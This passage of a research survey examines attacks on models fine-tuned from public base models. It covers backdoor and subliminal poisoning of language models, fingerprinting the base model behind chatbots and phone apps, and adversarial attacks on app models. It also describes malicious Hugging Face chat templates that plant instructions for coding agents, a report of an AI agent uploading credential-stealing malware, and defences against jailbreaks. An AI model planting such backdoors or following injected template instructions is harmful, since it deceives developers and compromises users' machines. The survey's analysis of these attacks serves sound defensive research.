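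Knowing the weights may also make up for not knowing the data. The basic attack requires at least one picture from the developer's labelled set. Without one, Carlini's attacker succeeded only about half the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. An attacker with the starting weights can find a suitable first picture by testing candidates on the model. However, Carlini's starting model had already learned the same ten classes from the first half of the data. A general-purpose base model that doesn't yet sort pictures into the developer's classes would help the attacker less.

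### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. In their best-known experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", initially the same model without the instruction, on those lists. The student also came to prefer owls, although the lists mentioned no animals.

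Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about why the student should start from the same weights as the teacher. In outline, suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from the common starting point. On any unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's is

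Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and usually moves partly along it. A student with other starting weights has a different J. Most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's also has nothing to do with the trait, so the argument no longer applies.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more concrete explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's representations. The vector makes the model favour the animal, but it also changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce this change acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference. Unrelated models arrange their representations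 differently, so a vector that explains one model's numbers doesn't explain another's. When Blank and colleagues added an animal or emotion vector to the OLMo model, it became worse at predicting numbers that the Qwen model had written under the same influence.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also trace the effect to accidental features of a model's weights. When they added the same random noise to the teacher and the student, the trait transferred 1.9 times as strongly in one model and 1.3 times as strongly in another. But they disagree with Blank and colleagues about the mechanism, because in their experiments the student did not learn a steering vector when the teacher had received a written instruction.

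### Which weights have to match?

Writers often say that subliminal learning requires a "shared initialisation", which could mean either the random weights a model has before pretraining or the finished base model from which two developers start fine-tuning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated the two by using small open models whose makers had pretrained several versions with different random starting weights, different data or the same data in a different order.

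In the table, a run counts as successful if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did. The gain is the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, across successful runs only.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs, Pythia | Median gain (points) | Successful runs, OLMo | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
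| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

In the second and fourth rows, the Pythia models differ in the order of their data, while the OLMo models differ in the data themselves. Some transfer occurred in every row, so no shared property is necessary for it. But sharing the same finished model increased transfer by far the most in both families. Sharing only the random starting weights produced much less transfer, and among the OLMo models it produced no more than sharing nothing.

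An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which base model the developer used, since anyone can download an open-weight model and use it as the teacher. Having the base model is much more useful to the attacker than knowing how it was made. The same is true of jailbreaks, since models from separate pretraining runs share fewer weaknesses to particular jailbreaks than models from the same run.

Subliminal learning may not need much data. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reported that GPT-2 abruptly became sycophantic, agreeing with users' false statements, after fine-tuning on about 250 lists of numbers generated by a sycophantic copy of the model. This is weak evidence about modern models, because GPT-2 is old and small, and the researchers graded its answers with a simple text-similarity measure.

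### Hidden influence without a shared base

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes a related attack that doesn't need matching weights. A teacher model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion wrote ordinary-looking answers to general questions, and student models from other families picked up the liking when fine-tuned on those answers. The attack worked for nearly all combinations of teacher, student and subject, including with Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the student.

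In tests on three additional student models, the share of answers naming the chosen subject as a favourite ranged from 6% to 96%, while models trained on clean answers never named it. By default, every training example came from the biased teacher, so the attacker controlled far more of the data than an outsider normally could.

Phantom Transfer is compatible with the experiments with numbers. Ordinary sentences carry meaning that any language model can pick up, even when no single sentence reveals it, whereas a list of numbers may carry a signal that only a model closely related to the teacher can use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) draws much the same distinction, describing subliminal learning as most consistent between models with a common base, but possible between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

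### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by that share, which implied that large models should be hard to poison, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

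Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. They used poisoned documents to try to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

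When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour, and other behaviours may need more. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool use in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded.

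Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and how much it weakened depended on how the poison had been distributed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether backdoors survive three later stages of training in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

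In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues found that a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one with 4,000 and 6,000. This may be because the influence in this test had no trigger, so each clean example showed the model how to behave in the same situations and worked against the poison. With a backdoor, the clean examples show how to behave when the trigger is absent, which doesn't contradict the planted behaviour. None of these studies tested this explanation by adding and removing a trigger while keeping everything else the same.

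### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A student fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

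Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains the task of writing numbers and the trigger name. If a is the part of the trait that the model associates with the task and b is the part it associates with the name, the poisoned examples determine only the sum a + b. In their model, training on these examples alone tends to assign most of the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't show up when the user asks about something else. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes a towards zero. The name then has to account for the whole trait, so the trait carries over to other conversations that include the name.

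The student and teacher in this experiment had the same base model, but the effect can occur without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which, again, a user with a particular name got different answers, this time with outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from about 8% to 72% when the user's name appeared. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding correctly labelled digits raised the error rate on pictures with the trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%.

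The clean data had the strongest effect when they closely matched the task and format of the poison. Unrelated instructions didn't produce the effect on their own. Knowing what kind of data the developer already has would therefore help an attacker exploit it. A developer could test a suspicious batch by training on it separately, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

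### Which attacks need knowledge of the pipeline?

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Must the attacker know the base model? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, lasting backdoor | base weights | the attacker supplies it | the type of task, and a way to show the model the trigger |
| Wen and colleagues, detecting records | base weights | the attacker supplies it | the records, and probabilities or confidence scores |
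| Feng and Tramèr, data traps | base weights | the attacker supplies it | a rough idea of the data, and the final weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, repeated queries | base weights | the attacker supplies it | a conversation with the final model |
| Carlini, known starting weights | unlabelled data | yes | a base model that already knows the classes |
| Subliminal learning | fine-tuning data | yes, for a strong effect | a developer who trains on the data |
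| Draganov and colleagues, hidden influence | fine-tuning data | no | a large share of the data |
| Souly and colleagues, backdoor | pretraining or fine-tuning data | no | a few hundred documents in the data |

The first four attackers don't have to discover which base model the developer uses, because they supplied it. They do have to get someone to download it. They don't need the private training data, but their attack can still fail because of the training method, for example if the developer trains only on answers or applies LoRA to a layer that doesn't suit the attack.

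For attackers who can alter only the training data, knowing the base model matters most when the poisoned data has no inherent meaning, as with lists of numbers. It matters much less when the data states or demonstrates what the model should learn, because almost any model can learn from that. Some attacks require no knowledge of the base model, including the one that needs the fewest documents, so a developer who kept the base model secret would still be exposed to them.

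## Observations of deployed apps, online services and model repositories

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker the right base model. An attacker targeting a real product has to find out which base model it uses, unless they supplied that model themselves.

### Public statements and files inside apps

Developers sometimes disclose which pretrained model they use. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes a programming chatbot on the website Poe whose page names OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as its underlying model. Suppliers can also reveal clues about their customers' models. Wang and colleagues noted in 2018 that Google Cloud ML advertised companies that had used its service to adapt models. The service's tutorial used InceptionV3 as the base model, so InceptionV3 would have been an obvious first guess for any of those companies.

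A developer who ships the model inside a phone app reveals far more, because anyone can unpack the app and read the model file. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Android apps and found 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running models on phones. They compared the layers of each one with those of public models by calculating

2 × L_match / L_total,

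where L_match is the number of matching layers that appear in the same order in both models, and L_total is the number of layers in the two models combined. If a 30-layer app model and a 28-layer public model have 27 layers in common, the similarity is 54/58, or 93%.

Of the 267 models, 182 were copies of standard Google components. The other 85 included 43 (51%) whose structure was more than 80% similar to a public model's. The paper also gives this share as 61%, but that figure apparently refers to the 52 models that closely resembled other apps' models. About half of the 43 matched versions of MobileNet, a small image model that Google designed for phones.

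A matching structure doesn't prove that a model was derived from a public one, because a developer could have trained the same architecture from scratch. Identical weights are much better evidence, and they also show how many layers the developer froze. Six of the 43 models had the public model's exact weights in more than 95% of their layers. The other 37 may also be derived models, since retraining would have changed their weights. In some apps, the comparison is unnecessary because the developer left the word "mobilenet" in the file's name.

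### Identifying an image model from its answers

A model on a server gives outsiders no file to read. Wang and colleagues found that they could still identify the base of an image classifier from its answers, provided that the developer had trained only the last layer. Such a classifier computes its scores as

S(x) = W·T(x) + b,

where T(x) is the backbone's representation of the picture x, and W and b are the numbers the developer trained. For each candidate base model, the attacker searches for a picture that makes T(x) zero, using the same kind of optimisation as layer matching. If the guess is right, only b remains. In the classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested, b was nearly the same for every class, so the classifier gave all the labels almost equal probabilities. If the guess is wrong, the picture produces an ordinary representation and a few labels dominate.

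They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the probabilities are equal and approaches 1 when a single label has nearly all the probability. Ordinary pictures gave a median of 0.941. They then tested seven classifiers, each built on a different base, with ten pictures for each of the seven candidate bases. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was right and at least 0.443 when it was wrong, so a threshold of 0.1 separated the two cases perfectly. The method even distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 that had the same architecture but different weights.

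With seven candidates, the test takes 70 queries, and the service has to return probabilities for all the labels. On the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, the coefficient never fell below 0.839. The test fails if the base isn't on the list or the developer has retrained more than the last layer. Even a failed test is useful to an attacker, who can then move on to an easier victim.

Wang and colleagues also identified the pretrained models behind the models they had built from Google's, Microsoft's and PyTorch's tutorials. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to attack any customer's model. The experiment therefore covers models built by a common public procedure, and the method's success on commercial products would depend on how many developers follow that procedure.

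### Processor timing

In *Decepticon* (2023), Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues identified text models from the timing of their computations on a graphics processor. Running a model once involves hundreds or thousands of small programs called kernels. The researchers plotted each kernel's start time and duration, then trained an image classifier to recognise the base model from the plot. On measurements from 70 pretrained and 170 fine-tuned models, the classifier was 90.78% accurate, and its accuracy fell only slowly as they added noise to the timings.

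However, the timings seem to depend more on the software that runs a model than on its weights. Several versions of the language model BERT-large had the same architecture but very different timing patterns, because their developers had used different software. Versions from the same developer had similar timings even when fine-tuned for different tasks. Moving a model to other software might therefore disguise it. When one developer had released several models with the same architecture, the attacker sometimes couldn't tell them apart by timing and had to send queries containing words that were in only some of the candidates' vocabularies.

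The accuracy may also be lower for a model the attacker has never measured. The researchers used 80% of their 1,787 plots, which came from 240 models, for training. If they split the plots at random, most of the models in the test set also had plots in the training set.

The attacker must also measure the processor, for instance by picking up its electromagnetic signals or tapping its connection to the rest of the computer. Someone using a bank's website can't do either, so this method is mainly a danger when the attacker can get near the hardware.

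### Language models behind a chat window

Identifying a language model from its text is harder because the same model can answer very differently under different instructions or sampling settings. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, note that methods with access only to outputs are less reliable than methods that read the weights, which are nearly perfect. They illustrate the reason with a single unit of a network,

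Y = f(WX + K),

where X is the input, Y is the output, W and K are trained numbers, and f is a non-linear function. An observer who sees only Y has to work back through f, which can compress quite different values of W into similar outputs. The slope, W·f′(WX + K), depends on W more directly. Under a simplifying approximation, Shao and colleagues prove that the slope contains at least four times as much information about W as the output does. Their method, ZeroPrint, estimates something like this slope for a whole language model by replacing words in a question with near-synonyms and measuring how the answer changes.

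In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions to avoid much of the variation in wording. Starting from 3,000 exam questions, they look for those that the base model confidently gets wrong, choosing the same wrong answer when the options are reordered. They also check that an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. Two models that share many unusual mistakes are probably related, but shared correct answers are weaker evidence because unrelated models may know the same facts.

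The choice of questions affects how clearly a model derived from a base can be told apart from one trained separately. On 40 random questions, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions agreed with its base on 32, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that same base on 21. On 40 questions chosen by Stemma, they agreed with it on 39 and 10, respectively.

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues formed 770 pairs from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. Detection was slightly better, at 93.5%, in a test that varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), sampling settings and other things a developer might change when deploying a model. Asking each of the 40 questions in four orders takes 160 queries, plus some to find a format that the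 target answers reliably.

A false alarm rate of 1% is still too high for some uses. If an investigator compared a chatbot with 100 public models, one of which was its true ancestor, they would find on average 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones, so a match would more likely be wrong than right. The investigator would also have to choose a threshold beforehand, whereas Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for the 1% rate on the same pairs they used to measure the detection rate. They also counted any two models in the same lineage as related, so a match doesn't show which member the developer started from. They warn against using Stemma as the only evidence in a dispute.

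### Why the methods disagree

Zhang and colleagues' tests of older methods are another reason for caution. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had reported high detection and almost no false alarms on nearly 700 models derived from five base models. Its method, LLMPrint, prepares text that makes the base model slightly more likely to output one random word than another, then checks whether the suspect model has the same bias. In Zhang and colleagues' test, LLMPrint had an AUC of 0.516, where 0.5 is guessing. ZeroPrint did little better, at 0.617.

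Chat formatting probably explains part of the difference. When the base model had no chat training, Zhang and colleagues prepared its fingerprint with plain text but sent the questions to many of the suspects in a chat format. All four older methods they tested performed close to guessing, or worse. When every model received plain text, an older method that checks how often two models predict the same next token reached 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate. Users of a chatbot normally can't remove its formatting, so the plain-text results are less relevant to an attacker.

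However, formatting can't be the whole explanation, because LLMPrint reached only 0.615 when the base and the suspects both received chat formatting. In each of these papers, researchers tested their own method under conditions they chose and found that it beat earlier ones. The newest methods may also do worse when others test them.

### Starting from the service's own answer

Li and colleagues designed AdaptPrint for services with hidden instructions and filters. An auxiliary model first writes a question suited to the service, such as a shopping question for a shopping assistant. The method then compares the service's behaviour with each candidate's in three ways:

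- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the beginning of the service's answer and continues it, and the method compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote.
- The service and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context.

Giving the candidate models part of the service's answer partly makes up for not giving them the service's full instructions. A long answer from a medical assistant, for example, shows the tone and level of detail its developer asked for.

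Li and colleagues hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts and tried to identify each one from a list of 27 candidates. With three starting questions, which took six queries to the service, AdaptPrint ranked the correct model first 80.6% of the time and among the top three 90.3% of the time. With one starting question, it was right 56% to 66% of the time. The average cost was about four cents per service. ZeroPrint ranked the correct model first in 48.1% of the same cases.

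AdaptPrint had to pick one of the candidate models, so every miss was a false identification, and it picked the wrong model 19.4% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore let it answer "none of these" when the best candidate leads the next one by only a small margin. Requiring a larger margin prevents more false identifications but also rejects more correct ones.

Most of these tests used unmodified models. Li and colleagues tested only two fine-tuned models, both LoRA versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with six sampling settings each. AdaptPrint ranked their base model first in 8 of the 12 tests and among the top five in 11. It also correctly identified the model behind the programming chatbot on Poe, but this was a single service whose model was already public, so the result is closer to a demonstration than a field test. A service that sends different questions to different models would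 be harder to identify.

| Method | What it identifies | Queries to the target | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | base of an image classifier with one trained layer | 10 per candidate | 7 of 7 | none in 42 wrong pairings |
| Al Rafi and colleagues | base of a text model, from timings | few or none | 90.8% | up to 9.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | whether two language models are related | at least 160 | 87.8% of related pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs |
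| Li and colleagues | model behind a service, from 27 candidates | 6 | 80.6% | 19.4% |

An attacker can tolerate identification errors that would undermine an accusation of copying. AdaptPrint's top three candidates include the right model about nine times in ten, so an attacker can prepare attacks on all three and waste only some computing time on the wrong ones. But identifying the model helps only if its weights are public, and some of the 27 candidates were closed models whose weights an attacker can't download.

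### Attacks on models from Android apps

In their 2021 study, Huang and colleagues also attacked ten of the app models they had found. Developers had apparently fine-tuned all ten from MobileNet, and they included classifiers for plants, traffic conditions and skin cancers. For each model, the researchers collected ten pictures and altered them with 11 standard attack methods, using the matching public model to calculate the alterations. Two researchers checked that the alterations weren't noticeable. On average, the app models mislabelled 23% of the altered pictures, compared with 7% when the researchers used a randomly chosen public model instead.

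The comparison supports the claim that knowing the base helps, but the numbers are rough, since one picture changes a model's success rate by ten points. The attack probably didn't cause some of the successes. With a random base, it succeeded on exactly 20% of pictures with all 11 methods on a model that identifies Pokémon characters, and on 30% with ten of the 11 on the skin-cancer model. Such uniform rates suggest that the models would have mislabelled the same two or three pictures unaltered.

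This also weakens Huang and colleagues' finding that app models more similar to their base were easier to attack. They report a correlation of 0.93 between similarity and attack success, but the Pokémon and skin-cancer models, which were the most similar to their base, also had the most failures that had little to do with the attack. Subtracting the success rate with a random base from each model's result reduces the correlation to about 0.76. Similarity still seems to matter, but ten models are too few to say how much.

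### From extracted files to 38 of 53 apps

The following year, Huang and Chen (2022) reported a much higher success rate in *Smart App Attack*, with a method that uses more of the information in an app's files. They searched 63,112 apps and found 53 with models fine-tuned from public ones. Their method succeeded against 38 of these (71.7%).

Huang and Chen first unpacked each app and extracted the model and its label file, if there was one. A TensorFlow Lite model can be run but not trained, so the usual calculation of how to change each pixel doesn't work on it directly. They therefore built a substitute from the public pretrained model behind the app's own. They compared the weights to find which layers the developer had retrained, then retrained the same layers in the substitute. They trained it to distinguish only two classes, the one they wanted the app to get wrong and another from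 the app's list. In a stronger version, the second class was the one the app most often confused with the first.

In laboratory tests on models derived from MobileNetV2, the substitutes worked much better than the public model alone. The tests measured the share of 50 correctly classified pictures that the target model mislabelled after the pictures were altered.

| Task | Public base alone | Two-class substitute | Substitute using the most confused class |
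|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of objects | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The weak results for the public base alone were obtained with attacks aimed at the base's own labels, and other experiments have also found that such attacks transfer poorly to a new task. Huang and Chen didn't compare their substitutes with attacks that disturb the base's whole representation, so the table shows how much better the substitutes do than a crude use of the base, but not how they compare with the best use of it.

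Retraining more layers didn't protect the app models. In another test on flowers, the simpler substitute fooled the model on 36% of pictures when the developer had trained only the last layer, and on 50% to 58% when the developer had also retrained 10 to 60 others. The developer of a real skin-cancer app had retrained all the layers of its base model, yet the app mislabelled 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma. The developer of a traffic-sign app had trained only the last layer, and the app misread 38 of 50 stop signs. An app that reads banknotes aloud to blind people got 28 of 50 wrong, in one case taking a 500-rupee note for a 2,000-rupee one.

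The figure of 38 apps doesn't show how well the attack would work on a model that stays on a company's server. Huang and Chen had the models' final weights, because these were in the apps' files. They used the public base only as a convenient way to get a trainable copy, and they acknowledge that someone could convert the files by hand with enough effort.

The 15 failures don't show that those apps were robust. Huang and Chen attribute some of them to missing label files and to too few available pictures for rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer. An attacker would also need a way to get the altered picture into a working app. The skin-cancer app analyses a photo the user has just taken, so an attacker would have to change the photo before it reaches the model or find an alteration that works when applied to the skin itself.

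### What criminals upload

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. Recent reports describe criminals on Hugging Face using cruder methods, in which a model serves mainly as bait or packaging for ordinary malware.

On November 26, 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two uploaders (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five used GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the site had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

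One uploader hid a program at the end of two model files, after the weights, where the software that runs models never reads. The program gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The uploader also changed the chat template so that the model would tell users to run a command, which would unpack and start the hidden program. A chat template is a small program stored with a model that formats each conversation before the model processes it. The second uploader's three models targeted coding agents. When a common phrase appeared in a user's message, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script.

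The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. One person can download a model several times or never run it, so this isn't a count of victims, despite the title of Düzgün's report. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two models with the hidden Windows program. Their uploader didn't add the instruction to run the program until November 26, several days after publishing the first model, so many of the earlier copies contained the program but nothing to start it. Hugging Face later disabled the five models, but Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

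The security company JFrog found another campaign that month. According to *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, an AI agent published a fake fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 on November 24 with files that contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a supposed Mistral model that had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no victims.

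These uploaders used the names of popular base models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) to attract downloads, but they didn't exploit any weakness that a derived model inherits. Their attacks would work equally well if the weights were useless, and a developer who copied only the weights into a clean file would leave the malicious parts behind.

### Are attacks on inherited weaknesses rare or just hard to see?

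The absence of such attacks from these reports may just mean that criminals have easier options. Running a program on someone's computer gives an attacker passwords and files, which are easy to sell. A prompt that gets a bank's chatbot to answer a forbidden question is worth much less, especially when anyone can download an "uncensored" model that answers the same question. An attacker who targets the base model also has to identify it and find a way to profit from the derived model's mistake.

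Criminals adopt published techniques when they are easy to use and useful. Düzgün notes that the company Pillar Security demonstrated malicious chat templates in July 2025, and uploaders were using them 16 months later. Wang and colleagues published their attack on derived image models in 2018. Criminals have had much longer to adopt that attack, so its apparent lack of adoption is some evidence that they haven't found much use for it.

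These attacks leave far less evidence than malware does. An attack prepared offline may reach the target as a single input. If a face-recognition system then admits the wrong person, the failure looks like an ordinary mistake. Even if the company keeps the picture and notices the alteration, the picture doesn't show which model the attacker used to alter it. The queries used to identify the base model may also go unnoticed. In Li and colleagues' tests, a filter for off-topic questions would have rejected 133 of 144 queries from an older fingerprinting method but only 3 of 54 opening questions from AdaptPrint.

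Scans of model repositories also find mainly what their designers look for. Düzgün's published tool checks for suspicious templates and extra bytes without running the model, so it would miss a backdoor trained into the weights. A single-day scan also misses anything the site has already removed, presumably including the repositories JFrog had found two days earlier.

The less likely defenders are to recognise an attack, the less the lack of recorded cases proves. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each attack, they would miss all of ten attacks about 0.1% of the time. If the chance were 1%, even 100 attacks would all go unrecognised about 37% of the time. Nobody has measured this chance for attacks on inherited weaknesses, but for a well-prepared attack it is probably closer to 1% than to 50%.

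Companies could learn more by keeping suspicious inputs and trying them on several public models. An input that works on the product's base model but rarely on unrelated models probably came from someone who had that base model. The test would be less informative for readable jailbreaks, because the strongest ones in Chang and colleagues' experiment worked almost as often on models from unrelated training runs.

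Attacks that cause visible and repeated losses seem more likely to be rare than unnoticed, since victims would have a reason to investigate. Attempts to learn what was in the training data could much more easily go unnoticed. Someone can ask a chatbot a few ordinary-looking questions and compare its answers with those of the public base model without causing any failure, and the people whose records were in the data would have no reason to suspect anything.

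## Tests of defences, and what to disclose when deploying

A developer who adapts a public model wants to keep its abilities but remove the weaknesses that an attacker can study in advance. Both come from the same weights, so most defences reduce accuracy somewhat or require extra computing time. Defences also need testing against an attacker who knows about them, because such an attacker may find a way around a defence that stops older attacks.

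### Moving representations away from the base model's

Wang and colleagues tested a direct answer to their own layer-matching attack. The attack relies on the base and derived models having the same representation at layer K, so they unfroze every layer and retrained the classifier under the condition that

Σ ‖|W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x))‖ > D.

T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the base and derived models' representations of a training picture x, and the sum runs over all training pictures. |W| gives more weight to the entries in the representations that the next layer uses most, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The developer raises the minimum distance D until accuracy falls too far.

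On the face classifier, the defence cut the attacker's success at getting a chosen label from 92.6% to 30.9%, and lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 98.6% to 95.7%. On irises, attack success fell from 100% to 12.6%, and accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.0%. But the defence did little against attackers who would accept any wrong label. They still succeeded 91% of the time on faces and 95% on irises. Retraining the face classifier took two hours instead of several minutes.

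A large distance from the base doesn't guarantee protection, because shifting every representation by the same amount leaves an altered picture as close to its target as before. The measured drop shows that retraining made a more useful change than that, but a developer can't tell this from D alone and has to run the attack.

The same shift would defeat Wang and colleagues' method of identifying the base model, which looks for pictures whose representation is zero. Their retrained classifiers did defeat it. Hiding the base model may therefore be easier than removing the weaknesses inherited from it.

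Wang and colleagues see no clear way around the defence, because an attacker lacks the private data needed to repeat the retraining. They didn't test an attacker who retrains several copies on similar data under the same condition and looks for pictures that fool every copy.

They also tried deleting random pixels and taking a majority vote over three attempts. Deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks on faces to 30.3%, but it also cut accuracy to 91.4%. On irises, deleting only 2% of the pixels cut accuracy to 51.9%. An attacker can prepare for this defence by deleting random pixels while searching for an alteration that fools the model. Another proposed defence, a vote among classifiers built on different base models, might fail if the attacker optimises one picture against all of them.

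### Training on attacked pictures

In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied untargeted attacks, which distance from the base model barely reduced. They first tested older defences on traffic-sign classifiers built on public encoders. None of 19 ways of blurring, compressing or otherwise degrading the input brought the success rate of one attack, AdvEncoder, below 40%, even at the strongest setting. Removing 60% of the encoder's weights lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points but only slightly weakened the attacks. Average attack success stayed above 50% when they trained a smaller model to imitate the encoder, and when they trained only the final layer on attacked images.

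The last result makes sense because most of the network is still the one the attacker has studied. Training the whole network on attacked pictures is more promising, but it can destroy the features that made the encoder useful.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Gen-AF, tries to avoid this damage in two stages. The developer first trains on attacked pictures, with a much lower learning rate for the encoder than for the new classifier. A penalty keeps the distances between the attacked pictures' representations similar to the distances between the normal pictures' representations. In the second stage, the developer disturbs the weights of one layer at a time to see how much robustness depends on each. The developer then freezes the layers that matter most and retrains the others on normal pictures to recover accuracy.

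Across ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and six tasks for each, the defended classifiers averaged 75.0% accuracy on pictures carrying Ban and Dong's pattern and 78.4% against the AdvEncoder attack. Accuracy against Ban and Dong's pattern ranged from 14.2% to 99.9%, so a developer can't assume the defence will work for a particular encoder and task.

Some of the figures are hard to interpret. One encoder fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of animals was 81.9% accurate on normal pictures after ordinary training, but 95.1% accurate on attacked pictures after Gen-AF. Either the defence greatly improved the classifier or the two numbers don't measure accuracy in the same way. The attacker in these tests prepared the patterns on the public encoder and didn't adapt them to the defence. Gen-AF also requires an attacked copy of every training picture and a second round of training.

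### Disguising a language model's weights

Tan and colleagues tested their jailbreak attack against six existing defences and one of their own. The table gives average attack success across models derived from eight base models.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Rejecting unnatural-looking prompts | 76% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals with each prompt | 70% |
| Reminding the model of its safety rules | 70% |
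| Adding 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 65% |
| Adding 1,000 examples labelled by intent to the fine-tuning data | 60% |
| Training the model to disrupt harmful representations | 59% |
| PGP-Guard (Tan and colleagues) | 26% |

Before fine-tuning, PGP-Guard changes the base model's weights without changing the model's answers. It shuffles the units inside each layer and rescales matching pairs of weights in opposite directions, so the changes cancel. A secret key determines the shuffling and scaling. Tan and colleagues argue that the developer then fine-tunes a model whose internal arrangement the attacker doesn't know.

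That explanation seems incomplete. A shuffled network learns in the same way as the original, apart from rounding errors, because each weight receives the same update in its new position. Nor does shuffling or scaling alter the representation that one layer passes to the next, which is what Tan and colleagues' attack uses. Scaling does affect training, however. If the developer multiplies a weight w by a, its gradient g becomes g/a. In the original units, one step of the simplest training method then gives

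w − (η/a²)g

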